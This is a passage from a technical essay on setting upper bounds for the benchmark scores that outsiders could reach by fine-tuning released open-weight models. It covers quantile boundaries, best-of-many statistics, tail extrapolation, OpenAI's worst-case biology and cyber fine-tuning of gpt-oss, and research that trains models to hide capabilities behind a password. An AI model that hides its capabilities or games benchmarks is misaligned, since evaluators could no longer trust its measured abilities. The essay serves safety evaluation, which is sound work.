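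The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard were generally higher than even the best scores in the new collection. The main exceptions were on MATH Lvl 5, where several models from new families scored well above the boundary. Scores rose mainly among models with high pretraining compute, with little sign of a general improvement among smaller ones.

For the other benchmarks, the boundary must be cautious for this population, because nearly all of the 1,346 models stay under it, while an exact 0.98 quantile would leave about 27 above. The smoothing may be one reason. The selection of models may be another, since people may like a model for its style or speed, and its makers may never have tried to raise its score on these six tests. The collection is good evidence about the derivatives people commonly use, but weaker evidence about what a determined team could reach.

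Zhang and colleagues also fitted the 0.98 quantile as a function of model size and release date. For 13-billion-parameter models, the fitted boundary rose from 0.03 at the earliest dates in the data to 0.94 at the latest on MATH Lvl 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, but not the weights. Later models of the same size may have had more or better pretraining data, so outsiders did not necessarily add 91 points to an old model by fine-tuning it.

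The rise nevertheless shows that a boundary can become far too low over time, and that pooling all dates can hide this. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a 13-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ operations after about 12.8 trillion tokens. The pooled boundary for that compute in the table above is 53.9%, against 94% for models of this size at the latest dates. The comparison is rough because the two fits use different predictors and partly different models, but a developer that relied on the pooled figure could be about 40 percentage points too low.

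Leaked test answers might explain part of the rise. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in another mathematics test, AIME 2025, by comparing models released before and after it. The later models did slightly better than expected from their scores on an older test, but with 90 models the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). It is still unclear how much leakage contributed to the rise on MATH Lvl 5.

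A developer could limit how outdated the boundary becomes by refitting it regularly. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for choosing which models to evaluate so that the uncertainty in the fitted curve is about the same at all levels of compute. Their method recovered nearly the same boundaries for about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and for as little as 5% on GPQA and MUSR.

### Reasons for avoiding the maximum

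Zhang and colleagues decided against fitting their curve to the highest score at each level of compute, partly because the highest score in a group depends on the group's size. The leaderboard data contain 633 derivatives of Llama 3 8B, for instance, but only a few dozen of Gemma 2 2B. A curve through the highest scores would mix the effect of compute with the effect of a base model's popularity.

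This is a sound objection to fitting a curve to raw maxima. But a developer that wants to bound the best derivative still has to account for popularity, because the more attempts a model attracts, the better its best derivative is likely to be. The developer can keep the two effects apart by estimating *F* from the data and choosing *N* separately.

Zhang and colleagues also prefer a quantile because they can check its coverage. If 2% of later models should exceed the boundary, anyone can count how many do. They see no equivalent check for a curve fitted to maxima. A release bound can be checked, though, if the forecaster counts releases instead of derivatives and records whether the best derivative of each past release stayed under the bound set for it. This leaves few data points, because all 633 derivatives of Llama 3 8B then yield a single outcome.

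The maximum would also depend entirely on one unusual model, which hardly changes the 0.98 quantile. That model, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Lvl 5, while the next-best derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B reached only 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several groups usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked answers or from training narrowly for the test.

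For a safety claim, the developer would need to know what caused the unusually high score, and could test the model on new questions of the same kind. If the score collapses, the developer can exclude the result, because the bound assumes that answers stay out of the training data. If the score holds up, one team has found a way to get far more from the weights than anyone else, and the bound should cover that. A quantile gives the model little weight in both cases.

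Zhang and colleagues aim to describe what a competent team can reliably achieve, without "assuming arbitrarily many parallel bets". That suits a company deciding how much to spend on pretraining, because it can't count on an unusually good result. But many people fine-tune open weights, and some publish their models and scores, so a malicious user can choose the best published model without having to produce it.

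### From a quantile to the best of many attempts

One attempt exceeds the 0.98 quantile with probability 0.02. At least one of *N* independent attempts does so with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which is 49.7% for 34 attempts and 50.7% for 35. If the boundary's true coverage is 96%, which is still within two points of the target, 17 attempts are enough to make it more likely than not that somebody exceeds the boundary.

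A quantile can serve as a bound on the best attempt, but its level has to be much higher than 0.98. For the best of *N* attempts to stay under *u* with probability 0.95, the developer needs

*F*(*u*)ᴺ ≥ 0.95, or *F*(*u*) ≥ 0.95^(1/*N*).

For 35 attempts this is the 99.85th percentile. A developer that does not know the shape of *F* can use the highest of *n* observed attempts as its bound, as in the 59-case rule. All *n* of them fall below the required percentile with probability (0.95^(1/*N*))ⁿ. For a 95%/95% tolerance bound, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

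*n* ≥ *N* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4*N*.

The last column of the table uses the invented normal distribution with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and treats both as known.

| Attempts *N* | Chance that one exceeds the 0.98 quantile | Percentile needed for a 95% bound | Observed attempts needed for a 95%/95% bound | 95% bound under the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
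| 1 | 2% | 95th | 59 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.49th | 585 | 55.3% |
| 35 | 51% | 99.85th | 2,045 | 56.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.95th | 5,841 | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.995th | 58,404 | 60.5% |

A developer that accepts a prediction bound needs fewer observations. If the attempts are exchangeable, the best of *n* observed and *N* future attempts is among the observed ones with probability *n*/(*n* + *N*). This probability reaches 95% when *n* is 19*N*, so a bound covering 35 future attempts requires 665 observed ones.

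The largest group in the leaderboard data is the 633 derivatives of Llama 3 8B. If these were independent attempts, their highest score would give a 95%/95% bound on the best of only ten further attempts, or a 95% prediction bound on the best of 33. A new release has no derivatives from outsiders. Its developer can run trial fine-tunes, but thousands of them would cost too much for a large model.

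Assuming a normal distribution gives a useful bound where counting does not. This bound rises by only 3.6 points between 35 and 1,000 attempts because the upper tail of a normal curve thins out quickly. It would rise more with a thicker tail.

### Attempts that depend on one another

Fine-tuners share datasets, code and advice, so their results are not independent. Suppose the 35 attempts use only seven recipes, and the five teams that follow each recipe get identical results. There are then only seven separate chances to exceed the 0.98 quantile, and the probability that at least one attempt does so falls from 51% to 13%.

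A developer that knows *F* can make its bound safe for any pattern of dependence between attempts by setting it only slightly higher than independence would require. The probability that at least one of *N* attempts exceeds a score is never more than *N* times the probability for a single attempt. To keep the total probability at or below 5% for 35 attempts, the developer can let each exceed the bound with probability 0.05/35, which puts the bound at the 99.857th percentile. Under independence, it would be at the 99.854th.

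Shared recipes are a bigger problem among the observed attempts, because they make the sample less informative than its size suggests. If the 2,045 observed attempts also come in groups of five identical results, they amount to only 409 separate recipes. That is just enough for a 95%/95% bound on the best of seven new recipes, but not on the best of 35. Developers should count recipes rather than attempts, both in the observed sample and among the new attempts, but leaderboards rarely make clear which models share a recipe.

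Fine-tuners also learn from earlier results and build on them. According to its page, *Djinn 3.2 1B* is a merge, a model made by combining the weights of several others. Its maker used the Benchmaxx outlier as the base and added four other derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B. If such work succeeds, later attempts start from a higher level and *F* shifts upward. The formulas above then give bounds that are too low, however many early attempts the developer has observed. Allowing for the worst form of dependence does not fix this, since it still requires the right *F* for each future attempt.

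### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the best score so far against the number of attempts. Machine-learning researchers use these curves to compare methods fairly, since a method can look better just because its developers tried more settings. Each attempt is usually one round of random search, in which a researcher draws settings such as the learning rate at random from fixed ranges, trains the model and records its score.

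The median tuning curve gives, for each number of attempts *k*, the score that the best of *k* attempts has an even chance of reaching. The best score has the distribution *F*(*y*)ᵏ, so the curve passes through the quantile of *F* at level 0.5^(1/*k*). At *k* = 34 this level is 0.98, so the capability boundary of Zhang and colleagues corresponds to the median tuning curve at about 34 independent attempts.

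In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) show that a single estimated curve can be unreliable. They compared two kinds of text classifier using 25 rounds of random search for each. In one sample, the newer kind overtook the older one after 13 or 20 rounds, depending on the estimator. In another sample of the same size, the newer kind never overtook the older one.

Their remedy is a confidence band that contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability. If *Y*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest of *n* independent scores, *F*(*Y*₍ᵢ₎) follows a beta distribution with parameters *i* and *n* + 1 − *i* for any continuous *F*. They use this to set lower and upper limits on *F* at each observed score, then adjust the limits so that all of them hold simultaneously. Raising the limits to the power *k* gives limits on the distribution of the best of *k* scores, from which they derive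 a band for its median.

To check the coverage of their bands, Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, running 1,024 rounds of random search for each. They fitted smooth distributions to the scores and simulated new searches from those distributions, so they knew the true curve. Their bands contained it as often as intended. A similar simulation, based on the text classifiers, tested bands from the bootstrap, a standard method that resamples the observed scores. With samples of 50 rounds, the coverage of nominal 95% bootstrap bands started near the target but fell sharply as the number of attempts grew. Resampling cannot produce a score above the highest one observed, so it misses the uncertainty that matters for a bound on the best attempt.

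The new bands also do not extrapolate above the highest observed score, so beyond some number of attempts their upper limit becomes the maximum possible score. Lourie and colleagues found that researchers need about 6.25*k* observed rounds for an informative 80% band up to *k* attempts. This is far fewer than 58*k*, but the band is for the median, and half of all searches with *k* attempts do better than the median. A developer that published the upper edge of such a band as its bound would make the same mistake as one that used a confidence limit for the mean.

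Both the bands and the 58*N rule require independent attempts from a fixed distribution, which random search provides by design. Lourie and colleagues stress that the curve depends on the ranges the researcher draws settings from. A developer can choose the ranges for its own trials, but outsiders will choose theirs and may train on data the developer never considered.

### Extrapolating the upper tail

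With too few attempts for a distribution-free bound, a developer can assume a shape for the upper tail of *F* and extend it beyond the highest observed score. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, provides a standard choice. For many distributions, scores above a high threshold *v* approximately satisfy

P(*Y* > *v* + *x*, given *Y* > *v*) ≈ (1 + ξ*x*/*b*)^(−1/ξ),

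where *b* measures the spread of the tail and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, the scores have a ceiling, and further attempts bring smaller and smaller gains. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/*b*), and every tenfold increase in attempts raises the best score by about 2.3*b*. With an invented *b* of 2 points, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds 4.6 points, and going to 10,000 adds another 4.6. If ξ is positive, each tenfold increase adds more than the previous one. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so this growth has to stop eventually, but possibly not before the score passes a dangerous level.

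*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies the case ξ = 0 to a related problem. An evaluator tests a limited number of queries and wants to know how strongly the worst of a million queries would elicit an unwanted behaviour. The method fits a straight line relating the extreme scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, then extends it. The paper warns that the evaluation set may be too small to show the behaviour of the extreme tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests similar forecasts on 7,725 queries, using 30% to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. It concludes that the predictions work for unseen queries. Both parts came from the same pool, however, so the test does not show whether such forecasts would hold for next year's fine-tuners, who may differ from this year's.

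Only the highest scores contain information about the tail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimators from this theory use an effective sample much smaller than the full one. For example, a forecaster who used the top 5% of the 633 Llama 3 8B derivatives would have to estimate both *b* and ξ from 32 scores.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive the shape of the tail from how training works, which gives a better reason to trust it. Close to the best settings, the average score falls away from its peak like an upside-down bowl. The chance that a random choice of settings comes within a small distance of the peak then follows a power law. Ignoring random variation between runs, the upper tail is

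1 − *F*(*y*) = ((*B* − *y*)/(*B* − *A*))^(γ/2),

where *B* is the average score of the best settings, *A* marks the lower end of the distribution and γ is the effective number of settings that matter. It follows that the typical shortfall from *B* after *k* attempts shrinks roughly as *k*^(−2/γ). If two settings matter, doubling the attempts halves the shortfall. If four matter, halving it takes four times as many attempts. The full model adds normally distributed noise from random seeds, so a lucky run can exceed *B*.

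They tested this with 1,024 runs in each of three cases: pretraining a small Llama model, fine-tuning DeBERTaV3 and training an image classifier. The predicted shape matched the best 34% to 57% of the runs. They then drew 48 runs from each case and tried to extrapolate. The distribution-free bands became uninformative after 8 attempts, while the bands based on the predicted shape stayed informative beyond 48. The shape-based bands contained the true curve whenever the distribution-free ones did. This is encouraging, but the test used three samples, and the researchers chose by eye where the tail began.

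The fine-tuning case is the closest to a release bound. Every run used the same model and training data, and only five settings varied: the learning rate, its warm-up, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the dropout rate. Extrapolation is justified under similarly fixed conditions, when attempts come from one stable process, the tail contains enough of them to check its shape, and the number of future attempts is not vastly larger than the number observed. A developer could reasonably use it to predict what a team would gain by running its own trial recipe 500 times instead of 50, but not what a new kind of recipe would achieve, because the fitted tail contains no information about that.

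The Benchmaxx model shows how large the resulting error can be. If ξ is zero, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*/*b*). On MATH Lvl 5 the gap was 40 points. Even if *b* were 8 points, as large as the runner-up's score, a gap that large would occur in only 0.7% of samples. If *b* were 3 points, the probability would be below one in half a million. The model's score almost certainly came from a different distribution than the others, whether its makers used leaked answers or a much better method.

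When such jumps are possible, a developer can use the best derivative of each past release as one observation instead of modelling individual attempts, as in the example with ten errors. The past errors then include the effects of any shared recipes, merging and breakthroughs that occurred. The developer must still assume that its own release will attract similar effort, and it has only one observation per past release from which to set the margin.

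## Fine-tuning recipes that nobody has tried yet

Every fine-tuning run sets a lower bound on what a model can do after fine-tuning, but no number of runs can set an upper bound. If, hypothetically, a thousand runs all scored 55% or less, an untried recipe could still reach 90%. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have brought out previously latent capabilities in numerous cases, "sometimes long after initial release". Claims that safeguards would survive fine-tuning have also failed when other researchers changed the test settings.

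### What turns tested recipes into an upper bound

Let *S*(*r*) be the score after recipe *r*, and let *M* be the highest score attainable with any recipe the claim covers. A developer that has tried the recipes *r*₁ to *r*ₘ knows that

*M* ≥ max( *S*(*r*₁), …, *S*(*r*ₘ) ).

For an upper bound it needs an inequality in the other direction,

*M* ≤ max( *S*(*r*₁), …, *S*(*r*ₘ) ) + Δ,

where Δ is an allowance for untried recipes. The runs alone cannot justify any value of Δ, so the developer has to add three things.

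A claim about what a model can do after fine-tuning must specify the classes of recipes it covers. A recipe class is a group of recipes that share a method and a kind of data, such as supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model.

The claim must also specify a compute budget and whether that budget includes the search for the recipe. A team might spend 100,000 chip-hours on failed experiments before it finds a recipe that takes 500 chip-hours to run (both figures invented). Once the team publishes the recipe, everyone else needs only the 500. A claim limited to 20,000 chip-hours would therefore not cover the original search, but it would cover every later run of the recipe.

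Finally, the developer must assume that future recipes resemble the tested ones in some specific way, such as being exchangeable with them. If 40 tested recipes and one future recipe are exchangeable, the future one beats all 40 with probability 1/41, or 2.4%. Without that assumption, the 40 results give no probability. Exchangeability is hard to defend if one team chose all 40 recipes in the same month, using the same software and mostly the same data.

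### OpenAI's worst-case trial of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to push the lower bound as high as it could by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and, separately, for cybersecurity. It assumed an adversary who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure US dollar budget for compute. The trial had a fairly clear recipe class, mainly further reinforcement learning, and a fairly clear budget, but OpenAI did not use them to state a formal bound.

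OpenAI tested the biology version on four of its own benchmarks, which cover errors in laboratory protocols, failed experiments, practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more. OpenAI tested the cyber version on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that it had kept out of the training data, and on five simulated networks where the model had to carry out a multi-step attack.

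OpenAI compared the results with o3, a hosted model it had judged below "High" capability in both areas. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The fine-tuned biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on the SecureBio tests.

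OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Its lead was often small. On the SecureBio tests, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so the comparison underestimated their worst cases. This matters for claims about how much risk gpt-oss adds.

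Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the width of the reported intervals, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. These zeros show that the models were far from reliable, but not whether fine-tuning had brought gpt-oss any closer to succeeding.

OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts. None added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. A user could do better by allowing more attempts. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. The budget for a release bound therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as the training.

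### What the reported intervals cover

OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its scores, but those for the cyber tests are actually 90% intervals. To calculate them, it drew at random, with replacement, from the model's recorded tries at each challenge and recalculated the share of challenges solved within 12 tries. It repeated this many times and used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval, so 90% of the results lie between them. The upper end on its own is a one-sided 95% limit.

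The interval shows how much the score might change if the same fine-tuned model attempted the same challenges again with the same tools. With enough tries per challenge, its width would shrink almost to zero, even if another recipe would have raised the score by 20 points.

If *T* is a recipe drawn from a range of possible recipes and *R* is the score it produces, the total variance of the score is

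Var(*R*) = E[ Var(*R* | *T*) ] + Var( E[*R* | *T*] ).

E[Var(*R* | *T*)] is the average variance from repeating the same recipe or evaluation, and Var(E[*R* | *T*]) is the variance from differences between recipes. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for repetition and 7 points for differences between recipes (both invented). The overall standard deviation is then √(4 + 49), or 7.3 points. Under a normal distribution, a one-sided 95% margin would be 3.3 points for repetition alone and 12.0 points for both. OpenAI's cyber intervals cover only part of the 3.3-point margin because they leave out the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed.

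OpenAI uses the intervals to compare finished models, and they are useful for that. It warns that some are several points wide, which makes it hard to tell whether two models are equally good. But a reader who took the upper end of an interval as the limit for "worst-case" fine-tuning would leave no margin for untried recipes.

### How much the trial may have missed

OpenAI lists three reasons why it might not have reached the model's full capability. There was fairly little training data, and it had gaps. For instance, it contained many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results by giving a model more help to track its progress and delegate parts of a task. Finally, many harmful capabilities depend on broad knowledge, which further pretraining might add more effectively than reinforcement learning.

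Some indirect evidence about further pretraining comes from comparing two OpenAI models. The hosted model o4-mini performed about as well as gpt-oss on general and biology tests, although gpt-oss had seen only about half as much biology-related pretraining data. OpenAI suggests that attackers may therefore not get quick gains by adding such data. That is plausible, but other differences between the models may have made up for gpt-oss's smaller amount of biology data, and only a trial of further pretraining would test the recipe.

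The main argument for OpenAI's method is that the tester was better equipped than most attackers. OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning techniques, the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and data that outsiders do not have. It says a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of that data. If such a team gains little, a less skilled team using the same kind of recipe will probably not gain much more.

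Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one form of this assessment as "a comparison of labor and skills". OpenAI compares well on skills, but outsiders' labour is harder to match. In an invented example, ten testers working for three months provide 30 person-months, while 300 outside teams of two working for a year provide 7,200, or 240 times as much. Much of that effort will be repetitive or poor, but some of the teams may be other AI developers. The outsiders also benefit from a year of new methods. The argument for a bound is therefore strongest for novices in the first months after release, and weaker for the best derivative model of the following two years.

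The cyber results are another reason for some confidence, because several different methods all produced small gains. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. It had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills and was not surprised that specialised cyber training added little. An untried recipe that made gpt-oss better at long tasks of any kind could therefore raise its cyber score without any cybersecurity training. The cyber scores of later derivatives can show whether anyone has found such a recipe.

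### How much training elicitation needs

The fine-tuning budget in a claim limits outsiders only if the capability takes substantial resources to obtain. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes between eliciting a capability that pretraining has already produced and teaching one that the model lacks. Someone with few resources may be able to elicit a capability, but teaching one requires more information. Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent capability may score no better than a model without it.

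They propose measuring the difference in bits. As the model goes through *n* training examples for the first time, the experimenter records its loss on each one just before training on it. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answer to someone who has the same model. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* · *L*,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The subtraction removes the bits that even the finished model would need. What remains is a measure of how much the model learned that also helps with new examples.

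Two models start out answering yes/no questions no better than a coin toss, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. After 1,000 training examples, both have reached 0.1 bits (all figures are invented). The first model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first ten examples and 0.1 from then on, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves at a steady rate, with an average loss of 0.55 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Both start and finish with the same loss, but the small amount of information the first model needed suggests that it already had the capability.

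*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families and to tasks ranging from arithmetic to complex reasoning. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. Sometimes a single example is enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the effort needed to elicit a capability by the number of parameters someone has to train. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. With hypothetical scores of 20% for the pretrained model and 60% for the fully fine-tuned one, recovering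 half of the gap would give a score of 40%, and recovering 95% would give 58%. The recovered share follows an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increases, and this pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families.

These numbers are upper bounds on the effort required. A success with 100 parameters shows that 100 are enough, but someone with a better method might need only 20. The results also treat the fully fine-tuned model as the 100% mark, so a method that recovers 95% of the gap to that model may recover a smaller share of what the weights could do under a better recipe.

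The resources fine-tuning needs depend on the type of recipe. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method whose updates can fit in less than a kilobyte and often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. This worked only with reinforcement learning on large models. A tester who had tried such small updates only with supervised fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that they achieve little.

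A developer should not assume that a smaller budget justifies a much lower bound. Cutting the covered budget from five million dollars to five thousand may exclude capabilities the model would have to be taught, but five thousand could still be enough to bring out latent ones. If a trial fine-tune produces a large gain from very little information, the developer should expect that almost any fine-tuner could repeat it. For capabilities that need more teaching, a trial with LoRA may give too low a score. *Bits That Count* reports that its estimates of how much information the trained parameters can hold predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

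All these measurements start from a successful fine-tuning run, so they cannot detect a latent capability that no recipe has yet brought out. Hofstätter and colleagues study that problem by training models to hide a capability unless the user gives a password. Since they know what each model can do, they can check how much of the hidden capability an elicitation technique recovers. However, a capability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knows about.

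### Predicting the result of a known recipe

Forecasting is much easier once someone has specified the recipe. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) did over 1,300 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a program to predict each run's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each run, the program receives 14 descriptions of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and ten measurements from the first 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss falls.

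On 370 held-out runs, TuneAhead's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of them were within three points of the actual score. (The paper's results by batch size are consistent with a test set of 268 runs rather than 370, but this hardly affects the conclusion.) Extending the loss from the same 100 steps in a straight line gave an error of 7.43 points. Adding three points to each TuneAhead prediction would have produced upper bounds that held for at least 95.1% of the test runs.

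Luo and colleagues trained separate predictors for two other models on fewer runs, and these predictors were less accurate. The error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and 3.75 points for Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. About three quarters of the predictions were within three points. A developer preparing a large new model might have only a handful of runs.

The test recipes also closely resembled the ones used for fitting. Luo and colleagues made many of their datasets by taking subsets of public collections, selecting topics or adding wrong answers, and then split the runs at random between fitting and testing. All the runs used LoRA with a small range of settings. Even within that range, the error rose to 2.03 points at the highest learning rate and smallest batch size. Luo and colleagues say the method still needs validation for full fine-tuning and for other methods that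 train few parameters.

A developer could still use such a predictor to search more recipes before release, abandoning the unpromising ones after 100 steps. This would raise the lower bound with the same compute. But the search would be least reliable for the highest-scoring runs, which matter most. When Luo and colleagues used the predictions to select runs expected to score above 50%, they kept 96% of the runs that did. With a threshold of 70%, which only 2.9% of runs exceeded, they kept 84%.

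One of their examples also shows that a bad result from one recipe is weak evidence that similar recipes will fail. A run that had scored 20.2% reached 48.7% after they changed the optimiser settings and removed duplicates and outliers from the data.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how accurate any such forecast can be. They fix the model, the dataset and the training algorithm, then consider the best possible prediction after *c* training steps. Its expected squared error is

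𝓛(*c*) = 𝓛ᵢₙₜ + *V*(*c*).

*V*(*c*) is the part of the forecast error that shrinks as the forecaster watches more of the training. The intrinsic limit, 𝓛ᵢₙₜ, is the error that would remain even after watching all of it. Under certain assumptions about the later part of training, *V*(*c*) cannot fall faster than a power law, *K*·*c*^(−α), so watching each additional step eventually reduces the error less than watching the one before.

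The researchers ran 1,500 fine-tunes for each combination of task and number of observed steps. Their normalised measure of remaining uncertainty fell from 29.8% after 25 steps to 11.5% after 100, but only to 9.7% after 200. These percentages are not errors in benchmark points, so a developer cannot use them as a margin. They do show that observing more steps of the same run soon reduces uncertainty only slightly.

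Uncertainty fell quickly when the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, but slowly on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Short trials are therefore least informative for some of the reasoning tasks where fine-tuning can matter most.

The name "intrinsic limit" could mislead someone setting a release bound, because the limit applies to one fixed recipe. In the variance formula above, both papers deal with E[Var(*R* | *T*)], the variation when *T* is known. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 7 points, a perfect forecast for every known recipe would remove the 2 points and leave the 7. TuneAhead also needs the first 100 steps of a run as input, which nobody can supply for a recipe that does not exist yet.

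### Leaving out one recipe class at a time

A developer can get some evidence about Δ by treating a known recipe class as unknown. It groups past fine-tuning results by class, sets a bound from all but one class, and checks whether the results from the omitted class stay under that bound. It then repeats this for each of the other classes. The scores in the table are invented, and each stands for the best result anyone reached with that class on an earlier model.

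| Recipe class | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions | 47% | 38% | 55% | 61% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions | 52% | 46% | 63% | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 44% | 71% | 78% |
| Further pretraining on specialist texts | 49% | 41% | 57% | 63% |
| Merging with other derivatives | 50% | 43% | 60% | 67% |
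| **Allowance needed when the best class is hidden** | **6 points** | **2 points** | **8 points** | **11 points** |

If the developer hides reinforcement learning for model A, the best remaining score is 52%. The hidden score is 58%, so a bound with no allowance would have been six points too low. Hiding any other class causes no failure, because the 58% remains visible. Barring ties, exactly one of the five classes causes a failure for each model, whatever the scores are, so the useful result is the size of the failures. The developer would have needed an allowance of 11 points to cover all four models.

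If a sixth, untried class is as likely to be the best as any of the five in the table, it has a 1/6 (17%) chance of beating them all. Without an allowance, the developer would have to try 19 classes to reduce this chance to 5%, and would struggle to list that many. An allowance of 11 points should make failure less likely, but the developer cannot tell from the table by how much, because it covers only four models and reinforcement learning was the best class for three of them. The developer has mostly tested what would have happened if nobody had thought of reinforcement learning.

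This is still a harder and more relevant test than a random split of the runs, which would almost certainly have put some reinforcement learning runs in the fitting set and made the errors look much smaller.

The result depends on how the developer defines the classes. For model A, the developer could split reinforcement learning into a version with tools, which scored 58%, and a version without, which scored 57%. Hiding either one would then lead to an allowance of at most one point instead of six. The developer should choose the classes before looking at the scores and hide closely related classes together.

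Hidden classes can also affect the remaining results. The stronger model that wrote solutions for the supervised fine-tuning may itself have been trained with reinforcement learning. Without that method, its solutions might have been worse, and supervised fine-tuning might have scored 48% instead of 52%. Merging would then have had the best remaining score, at 50%, and the allowance for model A would have been eight points. The table also leaves out combinations, such as further pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, which could score higher than either method alone.

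Most importantly, the table includes only classes that someone has already invented and found worth recording. Hiding the classes in the order people first used them would be closer to a real forecast, but the developer would still have to assume that the next invention will bring gains of a similar size. The developer could avoid this assumption by limiting the claim to the five named classes. But if someone then used a sixth to reach 90% on a model with a stated bound of 70%, the claim would remain technically correct even though anyone could download the model that scored 90%.

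## Forecasting for a model family outside the fitted data

A developer that knew every fine-tuning recipe outsiders would use might still misjudge a release, because the weights are new as well. Models in one family share a developer, an architecture and pretraining data, so if a forecast is too low for one of them, it is often too low for the others. Nobody knows how large this shared error is for a new family until people have fine-tuned its models. For example, several models from new families in the PROTEUS-2K collection scored far above the fitted boundary on MATH Lvl 5.

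### Why 200 fine-tunes can be worth seven

A two-level model divides a forecast error into a part that the whole family shares and a part that belongs to one derivative. For derivative *j* of family *i*, the error is

*eᵢⱼ* = μ + *aᵢ* + *wᵢⱼ*,

where μ is the average error over all families, *aᵢ* is the family's offset and *wᵢⱼ* is the derivative's own deviation. The offsets have standard deviation ω, and the deviations within a family have standard deviation σ.

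Suppose that a forecaster has errors for five families with forty fine-tunes each, and that ω is 6 points and σ is 4 (all invented). A single error then has a standard deviation of √(36 + 16), or 7.2 points. If the 200 errors were independent, the 95% upper margin for a new one would be

1.653 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/200) = 11.9 points.

For a derivative of a new family, the margin with *k* past families and *n* fine-tunes in each is

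*t* · √( ω² + σ² + ω²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*) ).

The term ω² is the variance of the new family's offset, and σ² is the variance of the derivative's deviation. The other two terms come from estimating μ. In the example, the sum is 36 + 16 + 7.2 + 0.08 = 59.3, and its square root is 7.7. Five families give five offsets, so *t* has four degrees of freedom and equals 2.132. The margin is 16.4 points.

This is slightly cautious, because 200 fine-tunes give a good estimate of σ but a poor one of ω. A standard approximation that accounts for this difference gives about seven degrees of freedom and a margin of 14.5 points, still well above 11.9.

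More fine-tunes of the same five families would hardly help. The table keeps ω at 6 points and σ at 4 points, and uses the cautious formula.

| Past data | Total fine-tunes | 95% margin for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 families, 40 fine-tunes each | 200 | 16.4 points |
| 5 families, 4,000 fine-tunes each | 20,000 | 16.4 points |
| 20 families, 10 fine-tunes each | 200 | 12.7 points |
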